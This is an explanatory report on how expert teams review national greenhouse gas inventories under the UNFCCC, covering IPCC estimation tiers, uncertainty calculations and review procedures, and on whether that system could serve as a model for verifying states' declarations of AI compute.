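# Expert review of national greenhouse gas inventories as a model for checking states' AI compute declarations

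## What inventory review is and why it might suit compute declarations

A greenhouse gas inventory is a state's own yearly estimate of the greenhouse gases it emits and removes, broken down by source (power stations, cement kilns, cattle) and by sink (mostly forests). States compile these inventories under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty that the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement build on. Experts from other countries then check the inventories in a process called inventory review, which has run in various forms since 2000.

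No comparable review exists for compute, the processing hardware that AI systems run on. Several researchers have drafted treaties under which states would declare the AI chips they hold or host. Any such treaty would face a problem familiar to climate negotiators, because the figures would come from the party with the most reason to distort them.

### Why states wanted each other's totals checked

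Some large chimneys carry instruments that measure emissions, but cars, boilers and cows don't, so government statisticians estimate a country's total. They multiply activity data (the measured amount of something that causes emissions) by an emission factor (the emissions per unit of that activity). A country that burns ten million tonnes of hard coal, at roughly 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, reports about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Statisticians must choose which fuel statistics to trust and which factor fits the local coal, and their methods range from simple defaults to detailed plant-level work, so two honest teams can reach different totals for the same country.

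Other governments care about a state's reported emissions total because it is the main evidence of whether that state is keeping its promises. Cutting emissions costs the country that does it, while the benefit goes to everyone. A government that suspects other countries of understating their emissions has less reason to cut its own. The objectives of the UNFCCC reporting rules for industrialised states accordingly include transparency about reduction commitments and easier expert review.

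It is harder to establish whether review produces trust. C2ES (2025), a US climate policy think tank, calls the current reporting system a critical lever for mutual confidence. IISD (2017), a sustainable development institute, makes a similar claim and gives two examples. Reviewers of Hungary's 2015 and 2016 inventories confirmed the reported information after Hungary explained it in detail, and the team reviewing Belarus recommended that the next review include a visit to the country. These examples show that reviewers did their job, but they are weaker evidence that governments trusted each other more afterwards.

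### Who writes the methods, who adopts the rules, who checks

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific body, writes the estimation methods. It issued the current IPCC Guidelines in 2006 and refined them in 2019, but it cannot require states to use them.

That power lies with the Parties, the states that have joined the treaty. In 2013 they adopted decision 24/CP.19, which updated the reporting rules to incorporate the 2006 IPCC Guidelines. They adopted the rules for review a year later.

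An expert review team (ERT) checks each national inventory submission. Under the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*, governments nominate experts to a roster, and the treaty's secretariat picks each team from it. The experts serve in a personal capacity. They cannot be nationals of the state under review, and that state can neither nominate nor fund them. One lead reviewer comes from an industrialised state and the other from a developing one. The team must not make political judgements.

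A reviewer who finds that a state has departed from the agreed method doesn't have to defend the method, because the IPCC wrote it. The state can't easily call the method unfair either, because it took part in adopting it. That leaves a fairly narrow dispute over whether the state followed the method and whether its data support the result.

### From a trial to a nearly universal duty

Review began as a trial, under guidelines the Parties adopted in 1999 for inventories due in 2000 and 2001. The trial covered only Annex I Parties, the industrialised states listed in the Convention's first annex. Experts met in Bonn in December 2001 to assess the experience, and the secretariat then drafted revised guidelines. The draft, in UNFCCC (2002), gave review four purposes, none of them punitive: giving the Parties reliable information, assessing each submission technically, checking its consistency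 with the reporting rules and the IPCC's methods, and helping states improve. The Parties adopted revised guidelines later in 2002, as decision 19/CP.8.

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997 and in force from 2005, set binding emission limits for industrialised states, so a wrong figure in an inventory could now affect whether a country was judged to have complied. Inventory review under the Convention became part of the Protocol's own review (UNFCCC 2013). Unlike Convention reviewers, Kyoto reviewers could replace a faulty figure with a cautious estimate of their own, called an adjustment.

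In 2014, decision 13/CP.20 put the review of industrialised states' inventories and other climate reports under one set of guidelines. The text describes the review as facilitative and non-confrontational, and it bars a team with exactly the same members from reviewing a state twice in a row.

The Paris Agreement then extended the duty to report from some forty industrialised states to almost all states. According to C2ES's *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice*, all Parties were due to submit a first biennial transparency report (BTR), which includes the inventory, by 31 December 2024. Small island states and the least developed countries may report at their discretion, and other developing countries may claim some flexibility over the data. Each state sets its own emissions target under the Agreement, but reporting is compulsory for most. This suggests that rival states might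 accept a duty to report their AI compute before they accept any limit on it.

### What a compute declaration would count

Developers train and run modern AI systems on AI accelerators, chips built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Operators install them by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and equates a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-type chips.

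Chip speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one basic arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Chips work faster when they handle numbers less precisely, so a speed means little without the precision. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines an H100-equivalent (H100e) as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A chip model that runs twice as fast at that precision would count as two H100e, so its conversion factor would be two. The conversion factor plays a role close to that of an emission factor.

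However, emissions are a flow, counted afresh each year, while computing capacity is a stock, the hardware present on a given date. The same chip is counted in every declaration until its owner scraps it or ships it abroad. The equivalent flow for compute would be the total operations performed in a year, or the hours the chips ran.

To get from one to the other, one needs to know how hard the chips worked:

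operations in a year = H100e held × 989 trillion per second × seconds in a year × share of capacity used

A state holding 10,000 H100e could perform at most about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. At 40 percent use, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and if the chips arrived only in October, about a quarter of that. In all three cases, the state would declare the same stock on 31 December.

A stock figure is still informative, because a state's stock limits how much computation it could do. Scher and colleagues rely on this. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and it would leave clusters of up to 16 H100e unmonitored, partly because such a cluster would need about two years to reach that threshold (at lower precision and half of full speed). The 10,000 H100e in the example, at 40 percent use, would reach it in about three days.

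Proposals for measuring the flow also exist, mostly aimed at companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI developers to report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. Lifland treats verifying the inventory of compute as a separate task. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every workload in hours of chip time. States would still most likely start with the stock, because counting chips doesn't require seeing what runs on them, which is the information companies and defence ministries will guard most closely.

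Inventory compilers have some experience measuring stocks. One standard way to estimate how much carbon a forest absorbs is to measure the carbon it holds at two dates and take the difference.

### What a treaty would want the figures for

The obvious use of compute declarations is to support a ceiling. If states agreed to limit their compute capacity or its growth rate, each would need a starting figure and regular updates.

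States could also use national figures to split the cost of an international inspectorate, since they might agree to pay in proportion to the compute they hold.

The figures could also determine when a treaty takes effect, as emissions figures have in climate law. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 Parties, including industrialised states that together accounted for at least 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, and the Paris Agreement had a similar two-part test. A compute treaty might take effect only once states with, say, 80 percent of the world's H100e had ratified it, because no state wants to stop while a large holder carries on.

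How a declaration will be used matters to a reviewer because it determines whether a state is tempted to understate or overstate its compute. A state has reason to declare too little if the figure counts against a ceiling or determines how much it must pay. If its growth is limited to a percentage of its first declaration, it has reason to declare too much, at least the first time. If holdings carried voting weight, a state might want to overstate them every year.

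No agreement in force in early December 2026 appears to require states to report national compute figures, and that autumn's diplomacy dealt with other AI issues. In September the US and Chinese presidents agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for the technology to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Also in November, ten states, including the US, Japan, India and the UK, signed a declaration on protecting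 sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026).

### Who has proposed declarations, and on what model

Proposals for international AI agreements often include declarations. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight and found that seven include a registry of chip locations and five include reporting of compute use. Their own scheme would bring most existing capacity under control through declarations that states make when they join. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts verifying the location of AI compute first among its policy goals. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ohgood a coordination body for compute governance*, proposes that an international non-profit keep a register of AI chips and their owners.

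The Scher draft is the most concrete. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would file a register of every cluster above 16 H100e, with the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. Each state would then update its register at least every 90 days. As precedents for declaring assets, the draft cites two arms control treaties, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, with its inventories of capital ships, and the 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear arms. One technical body would both coordinate the monitoring and revise definitions such as the 16-H100e threshold, roles that the climate regime keeps separate. The US and China could each veto that body's decisions.

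Other writers have drawn on climate policy for ideas about AI, but not on inventory review. In February 2026 the World Economic Forum published Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, which takes emissions trading as its model. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and require tradable permits for it, and developers with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. Christoph compares verifying compute to measuring carbon at the smokestack, which fits a single plant better than a national total, and does not discuss how states check one another's figures. Hernandez's *What the Paris Agreement teaches us about governing AI's carbon footprint* is closer in form to inventory review. It proposes a UNFCCC-style authority, but one that would track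 and verify the emissions of AI infrastructure rather than the chips themselves.

It seems nobody has published a proposal to apply inventory review itself to states' compute holdings, so the comparison in this report is new and untested in the literature.

Christoph's warning that "Compute is not harm" applies equally to compute declarations. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but ten thousand accelerators may forecast the weather or train a model that helps people build weapons, and an accurate declaration would look the same in both cases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls compute a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. A national compute total describes capacity, so any judgement about danger has to come from other rules that use the total as an input.

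Inventory review might suit compute declarations partly because a state's compute, like its emissions, would have to be estimated. Arms control has its own tradition of declarations, but a navy knows how many battleships it has. Accelerators number in the millions, sit mostly in private hands and change owners, so a government would have to estimate its national total from company returns, import records and sales data. The likeliest faults are the same as in emissions inventories, namely gaps, double counting and wrong conversion factors, and review by outside experts is meant to find these. Climate reviewers also compare a state's fuel data with international statistics. Production records might serve the same purpose for compute, since about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

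The case against using inventory review for compute declarations is that its designers were more concerned with sloppy or optimistic accounting than with deliberate concealment, such as a hidden power station. The review starts from the documents a state hands over. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the demanding standard that verification should work even against a state determined to hide violations, which means checking declared compute and also establishing that nobody has a secret data centre.

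## How the IPCC Guidelines make national estimates comparable

Reviewers can check a national figure only if they know which method should have produced it. The 2006 IPCC Guidelines set out methods for all kinds of sources and sinks, most of which multiply activity data by an emission factor. A few sources need more complex methods. IPCC (2008), a short official primer on the Guidelines, explains that compilers have to model the decay of landfill waste because it gives off methane for years after it is dumped. Emissions from burning fuel can be estimated almost entirely by multiplication.

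### One coal estimate in three tiers

The IPCC usually offers three levels of method for a source, which it calls tiers. Suppose a country's power stations burn 1,000,000 terajoules (TJ) of bituminous coal in a year. A terajoule is a unit of energy, and this much coal would weigh about 39 million tonnes. The default factor in the 2006 Guidelines is 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per TJ, so the Tier 1 estimate is:

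1,000,000 TJ × 94.6 tonnes per TJ = 94.6 million tonnes

The compiler needs one national statistic and one default number from a published table. The default is coal's typical carbon content (25.8 tonnes per TJ) multiplied by 44/12, the ratio of the weight of a carbon dioxide molecule to that of a carbon atom. It assumes that all the carbon burns. Because coal varies, the Guidelines give a range of 89.5 to 99.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per TJ around the default.

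Tier 2 keeps the fuel statistic but replaces the default factor with a national one. Suppose the country's laboratories find that its coal contains 25.3 tonnes of carbon per TJ, and that 1 percent of the carbon stays unburned in the ash. The national factor is then 25.3 × 44/12 × 0.99, or 91.8 tonnes of CO2 per TJ, and the estimate falls to 91.8 million tonnes.

The country's reported emissions have just fallen by 2.8 million tonnes, although it burned no less coal. A government with a target to meet could be tempted to commission laboratory work only where it expects a lower number. The main safeguard is that a state must also recalculate earlier years using the new method. Its starting figure then drops by about 3 percent too, so the percentage cut it can claim stays the same.

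For Tier 3, the compiler would add up emissions from individual power stations, calculated from each one's coal deliveries and fuel tests or measured by instruments in its chimney. If coastal stations switched to imported coal with a different carbon content, a plant-level estimate would reflect the change the same year, whereas a single national factor would miss it until somebody revised the factor. The improvement over a good Tier 2 estimate may still be small because, as UNFCCC's *GHG Inventory Review Training Course* explains, carbon dioxide from fuel depends mainly on the fuel's carbon content. Detailed data make more difference for methane and nitrous oxide, which depend on the equipment that burns the fuel.

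### Which sources deserve a better method

Higher tiers cost more, and a national inventory can have over a hundred categories. The Guidelines therefore include decision trees, flow charts that compilers use to choose a suitable tier for each category.

*Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule for choosing an estimation method. (It is a chapter of the 2019 refinement of the Guidelines, to which IPCC (2025) plans further additions.) The compiler first checks whether the source is a key category, meaning one that has a large effect on the national total. If it isn't, the compiler may use any method in the Guidelines that suits the available data. If it is, the compiler should normally use the better method that the Guidelines recommend for it, and should collect the data if they don't exist yet. If collecting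 the data would seriously reduce the resources for other key categories, the compiler may use a simpler method, but must explain why and make that source the first priority for improvement.

In Ethiopia, for example, cement production is a key category, and the government has started collecting data for a national emission factor. However, Benti Firdissa, an Ethiopian inventory official, told Hanle and Alcobé that the country was still looking for outside money and expertise to gather the plant data and samples it needed (*Promoting accuracy in GHG inventories through use of higher-tier methods*, 2023).

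To find the key categories, compilers rank every source and sink by its share of the total:

share = size of the category ÷ sum of the sizes of all categories

Countries treat removals as positive numbers when ranking categories, because a forest that absorbs a lot of carbon matters as much to the result as a power station that emits a lot. They then add up the categories' shares, starting with the largest, until the total reaches 95 percent. Every category included in that total is a key category. According to the reviewer training in UNFCCC (2023), the IPCC chose 95 percent after evaluating several inventories, with the aim of covering about 90 percent of their uncertainty.

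Compilers also rank categories by trend, because ranking by size alone would miss some sources worth watching. They divide the change in each category since the first year of the inventory by the change in the national total, and again go down the list until they reach 95 percent. Where the data allow, the Guidelines encourage a third ranking, for which compilers multiply each category's size by its percentage uncertainty and stop at 90 percent.

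Goodwin and colleagues apply all three to Finland's 2016 inventory, and the lists differ a good deal. A dash in the table means the category is not on that list.

| Category in Finland | Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 2016 | Rank by size | Rank by trend since 1990 | Rank by size × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing forest (CO2) | −35.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal and other solid fuels in energy industries (CO2) | 9.0 | 2 | 15 | – |
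| Existing cropland (CO2) | 4.7 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Nitric acid production (nitrous oxide) | 0.2 | – | 9 | – |
| Wastewater (nitrous oxide) | 0.08 | – | – | 15 |

Coal is Finland's second-largest category, but it does not appear in the last ranking because Finland knows quite well how much coal it burns. Cropland soils emit about half as much as that coal, with an uncertainty of 151 percent. The Finnish statistics office would probably learn more from a research project on soil than from one on coal. Nitric acid plants are on the trend list because they cut their emissions by 86 percent, and a country that wants credit for such a cut should be able to document it.

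The ranking depends on how finely the compiler divides the categories. Someone who split cattle into ten breeds could push every breed below the threshold, so Goodwin and colleagues advise against splitting sources that share a method and an emission factor. Because the ranking also omits any source that nobody has estimated, they ask compilers to use judgement as well, for example by looking at the inventories of similar countries or by adding sources they expect to grow.

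### How to work out the uncertainty

The Guidelines express uncertainty as a percentage either side of the estimate, wide enough to have a 95 percent chance of containing the true value. When a compiler multiplies two uncertain numbers, such as activity data and an emission factor, the percentages combine like this:

U = √(U₁² + U₂²)

Suppose the coal statistic in the example is accurate to within 2 percent. The published range for the default factor is about ±5.4 percent, so the uncertainty of the Tier 1 estimate is √(2² + 5.4²) ≈ 5.8 percent, or 5.4 million tonnes in either direction. If the laboratories know the national factor to within 1.5 percent, the Tier 2 uncertainty is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 percent, or 2.3 million tonnes.

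Adding sources together requires a second formula, in which x₁ and x₂ are the emissions from each source:

U = √((U₁ × x₁)² + (U₂ × x₂)² + …) ÷ |x₁ + x₂ + …|

Suppose the same country's cattle emit methane equivalent to 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, with an uncertainty of 25 percent, or 5 million tonnes. Together with the Tier 2 coal figure, the total is 111.8 million tonnes. The combined uncertainty is √(2.3² + 5²), or 5.5 million tonnes, which is 4.9 percent of the total. This is less than the sum of the two uncertainties, 7.3 million tonnes, because independent errors sometimes cancel.

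The cattle produce only 18 percent of these emissions but contribute over four-fifths of the sum under the square root, so studying the coal plant by plant would hardly change the result.

The second formula gives a higher percentage uncertainty for countries with large forests, because they subtract large removals from large emissions. Finland, which has excellent statistics, had net emissions of 31.7 million tonnes in 2016. Applying the formula to the uncertainties that Goodwin and colleagues list gives a margin of roughly 14 million tonnes either way, or over 40 percent of the net total, if the errors are independent.

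Both formulas work best when uncertainties are fairly small, symmetrical and unrelated. Finland's figure for nitrous oxide from wastewater fails the first two conditions, because its uncertainty is 419 percent and a symmetrical range that wide would include emissions well below zero. Compilers can use Monte Carlo simulation instead in such cases, or when two sources share an uncertain factor or the estimate comes from a complicated model. A computer randomly picks a plausible value for each input, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results gives the uncertainty range.

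The simulation's results are only as reliable as the ranges entered into it, and many of those ranges come from expert judgement. The UNFCCC's training material warns reviewers that such judgements are subjective and that one country's uncertainty analysis may not be comparable with another's. Hanle and Alcobé suggest that countries with small teams start with the formulas and focus their effort on improving estimates of key categories.

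### Why a trend can be better known than a level

Suppose the country in the example cuts its coal use from 1,000,000 to 800,000 TJ. Its estimated emissions fall from 94.6 to 75.7 million tonnes with the default factor, and from 91.8 to 73.4 million with the national factor. The levels differ by about 3 percent, but the cut is 20 percent either way, because the error in the factor is the same in both years.

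Errors in the fuel statistics may not cancel as fully, since each year's figure is based on new returns. If each figure is accurate to within 2 percent and the errors are independent, the country's 20 percent cut in emissions is uncertain by about 2 percentage points. In guidance from 2000, the IPCC cited preliminary evidence that the uncertainty in national trends could fall to a few percent for industrialised countries. Low uncertainty in trends is useful for climate treaties because many emissions targets are percentage cuts from an earlier year.

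The cancellation works only if the true emission factor stays constant. Hanle and Alcobé give the example of a country that estimates methane leaks by multiplying its oil production by a default factor. If the country repairs leaking wells, its real emissions per barrel fall, but the default stays the same, so the inventory doesn't show the improvement. Similarly, if an industry let its equipment decay, it would leak more, and a Tier 1 inventory would not show the increase. Tier 1 trends are therefore fairly reliable when activity changes but much less reliable when technology changes.

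### What makes two inventories comparable

The Guidelines ask every inventory to meet five principles. UNFCCC's training material defines them and tests future reviewers on a faulty case for each.

| Principle | What it requires | The faulty case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Enough documentation for an outsider to see how the compilers reached their figures | The state gives no source for its data on solid fuels in the cement industry |
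| Accuracy | No systematic over- or underestimate, as far as anyone can judge | The state uses a cool-climate factor of 5 tonnes of carbon per hectare for cropland, though most of its territory lies in zones with factors of 10 or 20 |
| Completeness | Estimates for all relevant sources, sinks and gases across the whole territory | The state leaves out nitrous oxide from pig manure in 2015 |
| Consistency | The same methods and data sources for all years, as far as possible | The state uses Tier 1 for lead production up to 2000 and Tier 2 afterwards |
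| Comparability | The agreed categories and reporting tables | The state reports industrial process emissions from iron and steel under energy |

Comparability also depends on conventions that have little to do with science. States assign emissions from road vehicles to the country where the fuel was sold, so a lorry that fills up in Luxembourg and drives across Germany adds to Luxembourg's total. They report fuel for international flights and shipping separately and leave it out of national totals. To add different gases together, they convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over 100 years, using a single table from the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report. A tonne of methane therefore counts as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide in every inventory. Compute declarations would similarly need to use the same conversion factor for a given chip.

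The principles can conflict. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *Comparison Between the IPCC Reporting Framework and Country Practice* notes that many countries modify the IPCC methods to fit their circumstances, which may make their figures harder to compare. The Paris rules allow this if the national method suits the country better, remains consistent with the Guidelines, and is explained.

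The Guidelines mostly standardise the categories, the units and the duty to explain. A reader comparing two countries' power stations can find the right line in both inventories and look up why the emission factors differ. This takes some work, and people who look only at the totals will miss the explanation. Identical methods would not necessarily make estimates comparable. If two countries with very different coal both used the default emission factor, their estimates would have different errors.

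### Small sources and missing numbers

A state may leave out a source if its likely emissions are below 0.05 percent of the national total (not counting land use and forests) or 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. The 500,000-tonne limit is the lower one only for countries that emit more than a billion tonnes a year. The sources a state omits under this rule must together stay below 0.1 percent of the total. Developing countries that need flexibility may double these limits.

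The UNFCCC's energy course shows how strict the rule is. In its example, an invented country emits 50 million tonnes, so its limit is 25,000 tonnes. The country has estimated carbon dioxide and methane from ships that run on liquefied natural gas, but not nitrous oxide. It argues that the missing amount is tiny, and the amount is in fact only about 3 tonnes (the course misplaces a decimal point and gives a tenth of that). The course still tells reviewers to object, because the limit applies to a whole category, not to one gas within it. Once a state has estimated a category, it must also keep reporting it for as long as the emissions occur.

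Where a table has no number, the state must enter a code:

- NO (not occurring) means that the activity does not take place in the country.
- NA (not applicable) means that the activity takes place but does not emit the gas in question.
- NE (not estimated) means that there may be emissions, but the state has not estimated them.
- IE (included elsewhere) means that the emissions are in another category.
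- C means that the figure is confidential.
- FX means that a developing country is using one of the exceptions open to it.

States may not enter a zero, because readers could confuse it with a very small number that the software has rounded to 0.00. The codes also help reviewers decide what to ask. Reviewers can check NO ("not occurring") against trade or industry statistics, and they can ask a state that enters NE ("not estimated") why it made no estimate.

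Even a category marked IE ("included elsewhere") can hide an error. In another case from the energy course, a country with no separate data on fuel for small aircraft counts it with petrol for cars. The total looks complete because the fuel is in the inventory, but putting it in the wrong category changes the estimated emissions. The default methane factor is between 3.8 and 33 kilograms per TJ for road vehicles, compared with 0.5 for aircraft.

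### How a state checks its own work

An inventory's compilers should look for mistakes before any foreign expert sees it. The Guidelines distinguish quality control, the routine checks that compilers make as they work, from quality assurance, a review by people who did not work on the inventory. Quality control includes checking calculations, looking for omissions and recording where each number came from. The Paris rules require each state to have a plan for both and to name the agency responsible, although they only encourage this for developing countries that lack the capacity.

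IPCC (2008) includes a sample timetable in which a country compiles its inventory between June and October, then spends a longer period, until April, on expert review, public comment and corrections.

For carbon dioxide from fuel, the Guidelines also build in a second calculation. The usual method, which inventory experts call the sectoral approach, adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burn. The reference approach ignores the users and starts from the national supply:

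supply = production + imports − exports − fuel for international transport − additions to stocks

The compiler calculates the carbon in this supply, subtracts the carbon that goes into products such as plastics or that the inventory counts elsewhere, and treats the rest as burned. An IPCC presentation on energy data explains that this method relies on conservation of mass. Carbon that enters an economy as fuel must either reach the atmosphere or end up somewhere else that the compiler can identify.

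Suppose the country in the coal example mines 650,000 TJ, imports 450,000, exports 40,000 and adds 20,000 to its stockpiles. Its supply is 1,040,000 TJ, compared with 1,000,000 TJ used under the sectoral approach. The reference estimate is therefore 4 percent higher, a gap of 3.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide at the national emission factor. The 2006 Guidelines describe gaps of up to 5 percent as typical.

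A gap shows that at least one of the two calculations is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. The missing coal might have gone to factories that failed to report it, or the customs figures might be too high. In Ukraine's inventory, the two estimates for 2004 differed by 11.0 percent for carbon dioxide and 40.5 percent for fuel, according to a review report excerpted in GHG Institute training material. Part of the gap arose because Ukraine had not removed fuel that industry used as a raw material. The reviewers thought the rest might come from mistakes in the underlying statistical forms and asked Ukraine to investigate.

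A small difference between two totals can also mislead reviewers, because larger differences within them may partly cancel out. In the GHG Institute's *Review Report for New Zealand (Example)*, the two estimates for 2004 differ by only 1.4 percent overall, but by −4.4 percent for solid fuels and 7.4 percent for gas.

The cross-check makes it harder to hide a large coal plant, because a government would have to falsify the supply figures as well as the plant's own. But both calculations often rely on the same national energy statistics, and if a mistake or lie were consistent throughout those statistics, the two results would still agree. The method also covers only carbon dioxide from fuel. Emissions from cattle, soils and forests, which are often the most uncertain, have no equivalent supply figure.

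### What tiers do for states with weak statistics

The IPCC designed Tier 1 to use statistics already available from national or international bodies, so that any country could produce an inventory. This matters because many governments struggle with the task. Hanle and Alcobé cite a survey in which 43 percent of the least developed countries and small island states named the inventory as the most difficult part of their climate reports. Most of the difficulties involved data and methods. For example, some countries knew the monetary value of the goods they sold but not the quantity, which is needed to apply an emission factor.

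A treaty that demanded plant-level data from everyone would have excluded countries that lack it or pushed them into inventing numbers. With Tier 1, they can submit a rough estimate, learn from it which sources are large, and improve those first. The Tier 1 estimate remains useful after a country moves to a higher tier, because a big difference between the old and new figures needs an explanation. The same arrangement could help states with poor records of their AI chips.

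Outside funding often determines when a country moves to a higher-tier method. Colombia developed a Tier 2 method for livestock mainly to qualify for programmes that pay for results, according to Héctor William Moreno Quitián, who described the work to Hanle and Alcobé. South Africa has looked for local research institutions to share the cost of improvements that donors won't fund. So the quality of an estimate may partly reflect donors' interests as well as the importance of the source.

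Making the rules workable for every country reduces accuracy. In the coal example, the default factor put the total 3 percent too high and more than doubled the uncertainty. Coal is an easy case, and defaults for soils and livestock can be much further from local conditions. The looser rules for developing countries reduce accuracy further. These countries may set the threshold for key categories at 85 percent instead of 95. On Finland's figures, that would cut the number of categories that qualify by size from 31 to 18, so fewer sources would be prioritized for a better method.

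Poor accuracy does little harm to global emissions estimates when the country is a small emitter. It is a bigger problem when a large emitter uses the same exceptions, and the Paris rules do little to prevent this. A developing country decides for itself whether it needs them, and under UNFCCC's training material, reviewers may not question its decision. They can check only that the country has named the exception, described what it lacks and given a date by which it expects to improve.

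## How an expert review team checks an inventory

The guidelines in UNFCCC decision 13/CP.20, which the Parties adopted in 2014, contain the most detailed rules on what reviewers may do. Teams used them to review industrialised states' inventories for about ten years. The Paris Agreement's rules have since replaced them for most states, keeping the basic procedure but leaving out some of the reviewers' powers.

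Under the 2014 guidelines, each Annex I state submitted its inventory in two parts by 15 April every year. Standard tables held the figures for every year since the base year, usually 1990, and a written report explained how the compilers had reached them. The latest figures were for two years earlier, so the inventories of April 2023 ended with 2021. The secretariat checked each submission before a team of experts reviewed it.

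### The secretariat's checks

The secretariat's staff start with checks that require little knowledge of emissions. They check whether both parts of the submission arrived on time, or within six weeks of the deadline. They also check that there is an estimate for every required gas, source and year, with a code such as NE ("not estimated") wherever a number is missing, and that any recalculation covers all years. Staff draft a status report within three weeks of the submission date, give the state three weeks to comment, and then publish the result.

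Staff then run a standard set of data comparisons to look for odd numbers. Many of these use the implied emission factor, which is a category's reported emissions divided by its activity data. A state that reports 91.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1,000,000 TJ of coal has an implied factor of 91.8 tonnes per TJ, whatever method it used to estimate those emissions. Staff compare this with the state's own factor in earlier years and with the factors of other states. A drop to 85 the following year would stand out because it is below the IPCC's range for that type of coal. Staff also compare activity data with outside statistics where they can, and look for recurring problems from earlier reviews.

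An unusual figure may still be correct, for example if a power station has switched fuels, so the secretariat leaves the judgement to the experts. It sends the state a draft of its findings at least seven weeks before the expert review, then passes the findings and the state's comments to the team. According to UNFCCC's *Inventory Review Reports 2022* (2022), the public can read the status reports, but these assessment reports go only to the state concerned.

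If a state submits its tables without the written report, the team should not review the inventory, because it would have the results but no account of the methods.

### Desk, centralized and in-country reviews

The guidelines allow three formats for the expert review.

| Format | Where the experts work | Inventories per review | Frequency for any one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | At home, each in their own country | Up to 2 | At most once every three years |
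| Centralized | Together in one place, such as Bonn | Up to 4 | Any year without another format |
| In-country | In the state under review | 1 | At least once every five years |

Only experienced reviewers may take part in a desk review, and they examine less than the other teams. A team that is not satisfied with an inventory can recommend a visit the following year, but it must explain why and list the questions to settle during the visit. A state may also ask for a visit.

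Every visit needs the state's consent. This could conflict with the five-year rule, and the guidelines don't cover what happens if a state keeps refusing.

Each inventory should have an expert review every year, but the secretariat could not always afford this. In 2013, under older guidelines, it arranged reviews of all 44 inventories it received, 11 of them in-country, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report on the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2013). In 2023 it arranged only ten, seven centralized and three in-country. UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2024) explains that the core budget for 2022 and 2023 covered 44 reviews in total. Teams carried out 37 reviews in 2022, and voluntary contributions did not cover the shortfall in 2023. Germany, Japan and the United States were among the states whose 2023 inventories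 had no expert review.

### The 20-week timetable

The expert review centres on a single week, and the guidelines allow 20 weeks after it to produce the final report.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| One month before the review week | The secretariat sends the experts the relevant material |
| Two weeks before | The team sends the state its first questions |
| End of the review week | The team gives the state its provisional main findings |
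| 2 weeks after | Deadline for the state to clarify points in those findings |
| 6 weeks after | The team completes a draft report |
| 10 weeks after | The secretariat finishes checking and editing the draft and sends it to the state |
| 14 weeks after | The state returns its comments |
| 18 weeks after | The team completes the final report |
| 20 weeks after | The secretariat publishes the report, with any written comments from the state |

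The state therefore sees the findings twice before the public does. The secretariat's check of the draft is meant to ensure that teams reviewing different countries treat the same fault in the same way.

Publication times varied widely in the 2023 reviews. The secretariat published Ireland's report 20 weeks and three days after its review week. Austria's took under 16 weeks, Canada's nearly 41, and Ukraine's almost a year. Even if the report was on time, a state reviewed in mid-September would receive the final version in early February, leaving only about ten weeks to act on it before the next inventory was due.

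### Who the reviewers are

Governments nominate the reviewers, but the reviewers do not represent them, and none come from the state under review. Reviewers must pass exams before they can join a team. The secretariat runs a training course, and anyone who skips it has to pass a similar assessment. In September 2024 the roster listed 2,838 inventory experts, but only 654 of them had passed all the exams for this type of review. Since 2004, every reviewer has signed an agreement that covers their duties, the time they will need and how they should handle confidential data.

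The UNFCCC pays for reviewers from developing countries and from the former communist states that the treaty calls economies in transition. Other industrialised states pay for their own experts. When choosing a team, the secretariat tries to balance experts from industrialised and developing countries and to include someone who speaks the language of the state under review.

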